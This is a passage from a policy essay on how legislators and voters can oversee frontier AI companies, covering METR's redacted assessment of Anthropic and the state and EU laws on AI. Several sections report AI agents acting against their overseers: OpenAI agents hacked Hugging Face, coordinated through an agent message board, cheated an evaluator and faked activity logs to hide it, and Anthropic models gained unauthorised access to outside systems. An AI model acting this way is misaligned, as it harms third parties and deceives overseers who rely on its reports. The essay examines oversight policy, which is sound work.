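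The group Humans First compared places instead of politicians and found that Republican-leaning counties with data centre projects swung away from the party (Fox News, *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms*, 2026), but so did much of the country. If counties with projects moved 8 points and similar counties without them moved 7, data centres would explain at most 1 point. Similar counties are also hard to find, because developers look for cheap land with good power lines, often near growing cities whose politics may be changing anyway. Fowler and Hall raised the same difficulty about New Jersey's beach counties and the sharks. Aronoff points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd District (*Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, 2026), but a single district is even weaker evidence.

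Stan reports that, in a tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If voters had been choosing candidates by their AI policy, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. They may have done a point or two better, which a tally of wins and losses wouldn't show. But for most of these candidates, party seems to have mattered more than which side of the AI dispute had backed them.

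Democrats who advertised on data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't, as Britschgi notes, but they may have been running in harder races. Suppose the candidates who ran such ads had expected to lose by 4 points and lost by 2, while the others had expected to win by 6 and did. The first group would have done 8 points worse than the second, even though the ads gained it 2 points. To learn what the ads achieved, a researcher would have to compare each result with a forecast made before the ads began.

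Tech Oversight argues that the more than 130 campaigns that attacked the technology industry must have found that such attacks worked, because campaigns test their messages with polls before buying airtime. Campaign staff have strong reasons to judge this correctly, but they also copy one another and hire the same pollsters, so their choices are not independent evidence that the attacks work.

Comparing winners with losers will also miss any influence that voters had before election day. On 21 September, six weeks before he lost to Hinojosa, the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centres. If he did this because he feared voters, then voters changed policy before anyone cast a vote, whoever went on to win. When all the candidates move in the same direction, as they also did on AI safety in New York's 12th District, an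 issue can have a large effect on policy and none on who wins.

### Private power and public votes

Some scholars doubt that elections can check large companies at all. *Beyond Party and the Pocketbook* summarises Charles Lindblom's 1982 argument that elected officials rule out policies in advance because they fear businesses will take their investment elsewhere. Political scientists call this influence *structural power*, and a company can have it without lobbying or donating, because officials can work out for themselves what would happen if the company left. If Lindblom is right, even if an election replaced every member of a legislature, the new members would still fear losing the same investment.

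*Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) makes the more radical argument that neither democracies nor authoritarian states can hold the power of AI to account. In Veitch's account, companies first build AI systems lawfully, before any rules are written for them. The systems then start making their own decisions, which Veitch thinks the law cannot classify as legal or illegal because no legal person made them. Meanwhile, governments come to rely on AI for their own work.

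The local votes are good evidence against Lindblom's version. Data centres are the kind of investment that, by his reasoning, officials should be afraid to lose, yet many towns turned them down. In Piqua, the officials who wanted the investment were the ones at political risk. *American Business and Political Power*, Mark A. Smith's study of American lawmaking since the Second World War, similarly found that business loses legislative battles unless the public supports it. The issues that unite companies also attract the most press coverage, so citizens are paying attention when those issues are contested.

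The votes are evidence against Veitch's view because they show that AI systems still need buildings and electricity, which governments can withhold. They don't resolve the point about autonomous decisions, but a legislature could make a company liable for whatever its systems do, much as owners can be liable for their animals, without deciding whether the system itself had broken the law. The danger that governments come to depend on AI is harder to dismiss, because a government that runs its tax office or its army on one company's models will hesitate to suspend them.

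Data centres were also a fairly easy case for voters. They employ few people once built, so a town loses less by rejecting one than by rejecting a car factory, and residents live with the noise themselves. Structural power also varies widely between firms. Culpepper's 2021 article gives the example of Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's government imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks but made generous deals with German carmakers, on which the country's growth depended. An American government could similarly be strict with data centre developers and lenient with the companies that train models, especially if it saw the latter as important to growth or defence.

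Voters can also pay attention to only a few issues at once, so in Culpepper's view they hold governments to account on those and leave the rest to organised interests. In 2026 much of their attention to AI went to data centres. The details of model testing drew little public attention, and company experts know more about them than almost anyone else. The split between Leading the Future and Public First might help legislators, since Culpepper notes that governments can play divided companies off against one another, as British ministers did with the large banks after the financial crisis.

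Even when the public wins stricter rules, companies often get them weakened later. In Grossmann's 2026 interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Culpepper and Taeku Lee, a political scientist at Harvard, give the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened the rules for American banks in 2010. In 2018 Congress exempted a group of smaller banks from some of its requirements. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023.

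They also describe a ballot measure that dealt with what companies do rather than where they build. Alastair Mactaggart, a Californian property developer, gathered signatures for a state privacy law. In 2018 reporters revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and legislators realised that the measure would pass. They passed their own privacy law because it would be easier for them to amend later, and technology companies immediately tried to weaken it. Mactaggart then wrote a second measure, more than 50 pages long, which allowed the legislature to strengthen the law but not to weaken it. About 56% of voters approved it in 2020.

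Campaigners could try the same with frontier AI in states that allow such measures. A state's voters could require companies to test models before internal use, and forbid legislators to remove the requirement. But few voters would have read the long technical text, and companies would probably ask other states for weaker laws. Amazon did this after California's vote, when it wrote a privacy bill that Virginia's legislature passed. A scandal that people could understand also helped Mactaggart. Without one, an AI measure might look to voters more like Harwood's review process than like a ban on a data centre.

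## Research on what legislators know about AI and how they find out

Legislators may judge an AI company poorly for two reasons. They may lack the skill to understand the evidence, as most people would with safety test results. Or the company may hold evidence that they never see. Training and good advisers help with the first problem but not the second, because advisers can't interpret evidence they haven't seen either.

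### Getting a legislator's attention

Legislators get far more material than they can read. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on what makes them look at material on AI. The researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, nearly all of them. Some emails contained a story about AI, others contained expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software (The Living Library). The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for a webinar.

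A story raised engagement by 30% compared with the plain email, and expert information raised it by about as much. The increase is relative, so if 10 offices in every 100 had responded to the plain email, about 13 would have responded to a story. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) also reports that arguments about ethical harm attracted as much interest as arguments about economic competition, in both parties.

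The results are fairly encouraging, since legislators' offices did not ignore technical material, though clicks measure attention rather than understanding. Stories also require an identifiable person to tell them about. Williams could describe the arrest to reporters, but a company's decision to use a model internally rarely has an identifiable victim, so people worried about such decisions will mostly have expert information to offer.

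### Learning from colleagues

Information can also change how legislators act. The political scientist Adam Zelizer worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and prepared briefings on 16 real bills. Zelizer met about 75 legislators, randomly varied which information they received, and tracked whether their positions changed. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Zelizer discussed how lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues and follow when those colleagues change their minds. Rutgers Policy Lab (2024) similarly describes state legislators with scientific training as trusted sources of scientific information for the rest of the chamber.

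If legislators learn this way, a handful of members who understand AI may be enough for a whole legislature. In 2024, for example, the US House of Representatives had a task force on AI whose co-chair, Jay Obernolte, has a master's degree in the subject. But anyone who misleads those few members also misleads many others.

Companies also employ many of the people who could advise legislators. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the UK prime minister, accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the minister for AI (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). People who can explain frontier AI to legislators can probably earn more by lobbying them for a company.

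Few surveys directly measure what legislators know about AI. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed American local officials in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT made AI widely known, and many felt poorly informed and underprepared to make decisions about AI. How informed they felt may differ from how much they knew. Members of Congress have larger staffs and may be better prepared, but Punchbowl's survey of congressional staff covered what mattered to voters, not whether the staff could understand a safety report.

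### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own technical experts. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, when members felt they relied too much on the executive branch for advice on new technology. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, sat on its board. Committees asked for studies, and the staff carried them out with panels of outside experts and people from the industries concerned. The studies described the likely effects of each option without recommending one. OTA completed about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

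The 1972 law also allowed the board to subpoena witnesses and documents. In principle, OTA could therefore have dealt with both problems by obtaining a company's evidence and having its own staff explain it.

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they wanted to begin with Congress itself. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year, so closing it offered a small but visible saving. Its critics argued that other bodies could do the same work and that its studies took too long to help with bills already under discussion. Some Republicans also remembered its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence plans. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

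The complaint that OTA worked too slowly would be more serious with frontier AI. By the time OTA finished a two-year study of a model, its developer would have replaced that model several times. A revived office would need to produce short briefings and update them often.

The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, already works in roughly this way. Its staff interview experts and write briefings of a few pages for members of both Houses. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has since reported on generative AI. The Congressional Research Service also answers members' questions. These bodies can help legislators understand AI, but they have little access to companies' private research. The GAO's right to see records, for example, mostly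 covers federal agencies and federal money.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders examine some of the evidence that legislators don't see. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, sent staff into the company from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

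Anthropic also shared scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used in training, and forecasts for a future model, according to a list by METR that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

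The most important public evidence is an index called AECI, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The table gives METR's estimates.

| What METR estimated | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Overall speed of improvement, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 times |
| Growth in AECI scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
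| The same growth, under other choices of method | | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same growth, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times | |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | About 80% | Substantially uncertain |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

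If the main estimate is right, a two-year term in the House of Representatives now covers about four years of progress at the old rate. The figure is 2.6 years at the low end of METR's range and six at the high end. That difference matters to a legislator deciding how often a law on frontier AI should come up for review. The cause of the acceleration matters too. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed, the company without AI's help would have been improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Acceleration caused by AI could continue, because better models may do more of the research on the next ones.

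### What Anthropic removed

Under the terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR wrote in the report that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Mowshowitz, the missing parts include an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. A legislator trying to judge whether the acceleration will last would probably want that analysis most.

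Readers of the public version therefore have to take much of METR's case on trust. They have some reason to trust it, because METR took no payment and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic has also said it broadly agrees with the conclusions, but its agreement is weaker support than it looks because the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that progress is fast.

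An earlier Anthropic report shows how much readers of the public version can miss. In that version, published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

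The public sentence was defensible, but it would have worried a legislator less than the private version. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

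Full access would have left some doubt. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. A legislator with the complete report would still need help from people with METR's skills.

### Legislators who asked for more

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for METR's full report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, again because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

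In a reply under the same title, Byrne (2026) asked that day for a confidential copy of the report by 11 December. Byrne argued that a good reason for not publishing something is not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. This seems right, although Anthropic could reasonably fear a leak. Letting members read the report under supervision, without taking copies, would reduce that risk.

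Byrne also wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety, but this is less clear. Keeping research methods from rivals protects Anthropic's lead, but it also keeps those rivals from speeding up, which is a safety benefit if the whole industry is moving too fast. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive influenced the decision.

Committees of the House of Commons can formally demand documents. In 2018 one obtained internal Facebook papers this way from an American software executive who was visiting London. The power is much harder to use against someone who stays abroad, so a company with its records in San Francisco risks little by refusing.

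The US Congress is better placed to get this information because it can issue subpoenas. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, urges it to subpoena Anthropic. A committee could use METR's table of redacted evidence to work out roughly what to request.

So far, members of Congress have mostly used letters to find out about AI. In August 2026, 51 House Democrats asked OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their AI agents had escaped tests and hacked other companies (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Both companies sent some information. Greg Casar, who led the letters, judged that neither had been open enough (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Democrats were then in the minority and could only ask, but from January 2027 they will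 chair the House committees and can issue subpoenas.

Agencies can also demand evidence. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, sought testimony from Anthropic's executives in October. That testimony would go to the agency's officials, and legislators would still have to get it from them.

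### Unreleased models

A legislator who tried every AI model on sale could still misjudge the speed of progress. Mowshowitz points out that, from the public models alone, one could reasonably argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Scores for models used only inside Anthropic undermine that argument, and the most recent of these scores raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

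The UK government can learn about some models before release. On 30 November 2026, the MP David Reed asked whether ministers had spoken to the United States about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. In the UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026), the minister Chris Elmore did not say whether they had. He replied that the two governments talk regularly about AI and that Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before deployment. The institute's staff may know a good deal about these models, but Elmore's answer included none of their results.

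### The cryptography discoveries

Outsiders can check some evidence about AI but not all of it. On 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) recount in *The world is not ending* that independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. An expert advising a legislature could have made the same assessment.

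The second announcement gave outsiders nothing to assess. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

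Secrecy is easier to justify here than for METR's report, because publishing the method could help criminals or hostile states break the encryption. But without the dates, outsiders can't work out how long the government knew before it warned the public.

That warning came on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, though these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies supported the call to upgrade after private briefings, according to Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026). One was Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that he had been "briefed on something" and called it a big deal.

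None of these accounts mentions a briefing for Congress or any other legislature, though one may have taken place in secret. US law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees of both chambers informed about intelligence activities, but a private company's mathematical discovery may not count as an intelligence activity. On the public record, an executive at Cloudflare learned about the problem before legislators did, although legislators might have to fund the solution.

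In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". Officials who persuade companies to delay or restrict a model exercise a kind of control in advance. But if legislators don't know what the officials asked for, they can't judge whether it was too much or too little, and voters can't judge how well legislators are overseeing the officials.

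### Inspections and complaints

In a 1984 article, McCubbins and Schwartz answered critics who accused Congress of neglecting oversight. They thought it sensible for legislators to rely more on outside complaints, which they called fire alarms, than on routine inspections, which they called police patrols. Inspectors see only a sample of what goes on, so they miss most violations, and many of the ones they find don't bother any voter. Complaints point legislators to problems that somebody cares about, and the people who complain do most of the monitoring at their own expense. A legislator who solves one of these problems also gets credit for it.

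For this to work, someone has to notice the problem, recognise what caused it and be able to report it safely. Users of a chatbot can often do this. The public can't do it for a model it has never heard of, so only the company's employees could.

If ten employees know about an unsafe training run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that anyone does is about 10%. If legal protection raised each employee's chance to 5%, the overall chance would rise to 40%. Protecting employees could therefore help a lot, though this calculation is optimistic because people who see their colleagues keep quiet tend to keep quiet themselves.

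It also assumes that employees understand what they have seen. OpenAI's engineers took about two months to understand what their agents' unauthorised traffic meant. The agents had also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Protecting employees would not have produced an earlier warning, because the engineers did not yet know they had anything to report.

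After a rival's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own past tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. This search was closer to a patrol than to an alarm. Onwurah's committee cited press reports of the OpenAI incident and had to ask the minister what reporting requirements existed. Since the previous year, California, New York and the European Union have begun to put some reporting duties into law.

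Small inspections have also found problems. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which its staff tested how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their own AI agents. Both exercises found previously unknown vulnerabilities. If a company's monitoring doesn't work, its employees may never receive the warnings they are supposed to pass on, so complaints about internal AI use depend partly on someone having tested the monitoring.

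These inspections were voluntary for the companies, and METR had no power to stop anything. A legislature could make them compulsory. But routine inspections win few votes, so legislators have less reason to choose them than any other method, even though they would learn the most about companies' internal use of AI that way.

### Medicine and aviation

Legislators regulate medicine and aviation, though very few of them could analyse a drug trial or check the design of a wing. They decide how much safety they want, create an agency with the necessary experts and hold it responsible for the results. This is a good argument that legislators don't have to understand AI before they can regulate it, but it depends on several conditions that frontier AI doesn't yet meet.

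A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration its trial results and details of how it makes the drug, including trade secrets. Federal law forbids the agency's staff to reveal those secrets, but does not allow them to use that ban as a reason to withhold the secrets from the responsible committees of Congress. Drug companies compete over secrets at least as fiercely as AI companies do, and they have operated under these rules for decades.

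People outside the industry also have to be able to recognise failure. Plane crashes make the news, and a legislator with no engineering knowledge can track yearly deaths. Once a drug is on sale, doctors and university researchers can study it, often independently of its maker. Far fewer people outside the AI companies can study the strongest models, and METR's uncertainty about Anthropic's data suggests that experts don't yet agree on what to measure.

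Even aviation's system has failed when a manufacturer knew more than its regulator. The US aviation agency let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and it did not fully understand a new part of the plane's flight-control software. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress then investigated and tightened the law, which it could do because the crashes had made it obvious that something was wrong.

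Drugs and aircraft also stay much the same while officials examine them. The Food and Drug Administration aims to complete a standard review of a new drug in about ten months. In that time, a frontier AI company may replace the model under review and use it to help build the next one.

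## Laws passed in California, New York and the European Union

Passing a law usually takes longer than reviewing a drug. In a 2011 book, the American legal scholar Gary Marchant gave two causes for the *pacing problem*, in which law falls behind technology. The first is that legislators write statutes for the technology they know, so the statutes go out of date. The second is that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at revising them.

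Legislators face a harder problem than slowness, and working faster would not solve it. The British scholar David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can easily change how it develops but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A city council could easily have kept cars out in 1900, but it had no idea what a century of cars would do to the city.

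*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy, in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies and late ones may leave people exposed to serious risks. Collingridge doubted that forecasts would ever be good enough to escape the dilemma, and advised keeping technologies easy to correct. For frontier AI, that advice would favour a law requiring companies to be able to shut a model down, and would count against releasing a powerful model for anyone to download, since nobody can recall the copies.

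### From proposal to enforceable duty

The fastest of these laws was proposed about a year before its first requirements took effect, and the last part of the EU's law will take effect more than seven years after the law was proposed.

| Law | Proposed | Outcome | Duties apply from | Months from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | None |
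| California SB 53 | January 2025 | Signed September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | In force August 2024 | 2 August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 51, or 63 to the first fines |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | In force August 2024, delayed July 2026 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | 79 and 87 |

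California's first attempt, SB 1047, reached the governor within eight months. In August 2024, before the legislature passed the bill, eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

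Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies manage their own risks and disclose how, and the government checks what they disclose. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, already had a smaller bill before the legislature. On 9 July 2025 he expanded it to follow the experts' advice, as announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

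A legislature can move quickly once the groundwork is done. But in California that groundwork included a failed bill, SB 1047, and an expert report, and nearly 23 months passed between the bill's introduction and the day the state's first duties took effect.

New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about three months after its introduction, but it will not apply until almost nineteen months after its passage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says she signed on the condition that legislators amend it. Legislators introduced the amendments on 8 January 2026, the Senate passed them by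 58 votes to 1, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to AI Law Wiki. New York therefore amended the law before any company had to comply with it. Federal agencies may also challenge the law, because a presidential order of December 2025 told them to challenge state AI laws.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It banned a few uses and set strict conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing whom to hire or who gets credit. A model with many uses doesn't fit this scheme well, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. They reached agreement in December 2023.

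The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It delayed the rules by sixteen months for stand-alone systems and by twelve months for AI built into products such as machinery.

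The EU took over three years to pass the AI Act and about eight months to pass a law delaying part of it, though a delay is easier to agree on than new obligations. The amending law also added two prohibited uses, which took effect on 2 December 2026, and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which include frontier AI.

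### How far AI moved in the meantime

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test models. When Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, weeks after Newsom's veto, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. By the end of 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, they solved 40%. They reached 94% in September 2026, more than three months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect.

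Even optimists did not expect this. In August 2025, Todd forecast that models would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, a more optimistic forecast than most (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). A legislator who trusted the first figure would have expected models to solve about a third of the problems when the RAISE Act took effect, but they solved nearly three times as many well before then.

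AI researchers were no better at predicting progress on the hardest mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By his account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A legislature that waited for experts to agree that powerful AI was close would have acted too late.

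Mathematics tests don't measure how dangerous a model is. A law can also stay useful as models improve. For example, a duty to report accidents applies to a 2026 model as well as it did to a 2023 one. Rapid progress weakens laws more when they name particular techniques or assume companies will have years to fix a problem before a stronger model arrives.

### Who must report what

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in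 a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.

A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model, and say how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessments covering internal use of its models.

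This last duty makes SB 53 more relevant to unreleased models than a product law would be, but the public can't see the summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their assessments of internal models, but legislators removed that requirement late in the process, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. Starting in 2027, the office will send legislators a yearly report on safety incidents, which must leave out trade secrets, according to the copy of the statute on CounselStack. Because the report covers incidents, legislators could learn nothing from it about internal risks that haven't yet caused one.

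New York's amended law follows California's closely. The original version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version instead uses a revenue test for large developers. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has passed a broadly similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

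The EU sets its threshold for the strictest duties ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. A company must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching it, or of knowing that it will. It must test the model, reduce any "systemic" risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. The duties depend on the company putting the model on the European market, so a model it uses only for its own work mostly falls outside them.

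### Who can stop a model

Most of these laws do more to inform a government about frontier AI than to let the government act on it. The table shows whether each law, or each version of it, restricts a company's decisions.

| Law | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Only with a safety plan and a way to shut the model down | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable |
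| SB 53 | No power to stop it | No power to stop it | No power to stop it |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | No power to stop it | No power to stop it | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable |
| RAISE Act, final version | No power to stop it | No power to stop it | No power to stop it |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No power to stop it | Little or none | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

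Neither of the two American bills that would have forbidden some AI releases became law with that ban intact. Both would have set conditions before release, but less firmly than a licence does, because nobody would have had to approve a model in advance. The company would have judged whether its own model was too risky, and the state would have had to challenge that judgement in court.

SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks and reports even if no harm has occurred, but the state can act on what it learns only by suing after a company breaches the law. A company could publish a report describing a serious danger and legally release the model the same day, provided that its own framework allowed this.

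The framework is the closest California comes to limiting training or release. If a company promises to delay any model that passes a certain danger level, releasing such a model would violate SB 53. But the company can change the promise if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. KQED reports that four leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger levels, according to the Future of Life Institute. In Bovens's terms, SB 53 requires a company to explain such a change but gives no forum the power to reject it.

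The EU's power to withdraw a model is stronger but applies mainly after release. The EU has delayed the AI Act's strictest advance control, under which makers of high-risk systems must show that the systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them.

The penalties in these laws vary even more than the powers they grant. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring the case, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million. New York can fine a company $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the version passed in June 2025. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

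By Todd's figures, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in September 2026. At that rate, $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue, and 3% of annual revenue is nearly $2 billion. A company might pay a $1 million penalty without changing anything, but it would have good reason to avoid a 3% penalty if it believed that the Commission would impose it.

### The hack that nobody had to report

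SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI's engineers had seen early signs of the incident in May but failed to understand them. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack after finding a message board that agents had set up inside OpenAI's systems. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state.

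Companies must report four kinds of incident, and the threshold is high. Three involve death, injury or harm from an actual catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens during a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the wording is open to argument. The exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, and the agents faked parts of their activity logs without being told to. It would be harder to prove that this deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. A company deciding for itself whether to report will probably read such a reporting requirement narrowly.

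An earlier draft of SB 53 would have covered more incidents, but legislators narrowed some categories to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law therefore excludes most near misses, which aviation regulators collect because they reveal a danger before anyone dies. Near misses would also help with Collingridge's dilemma, since they provide evidence while a technology is still fairly easy to change. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce such evidence for later laws. It failed to do so in this case, because the details came from the companies and from investigators whom OpenAI chose to admit.

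Those investigators examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. An auditor appointed under a law might have insisted on examining the earlier activity and assessing the response.

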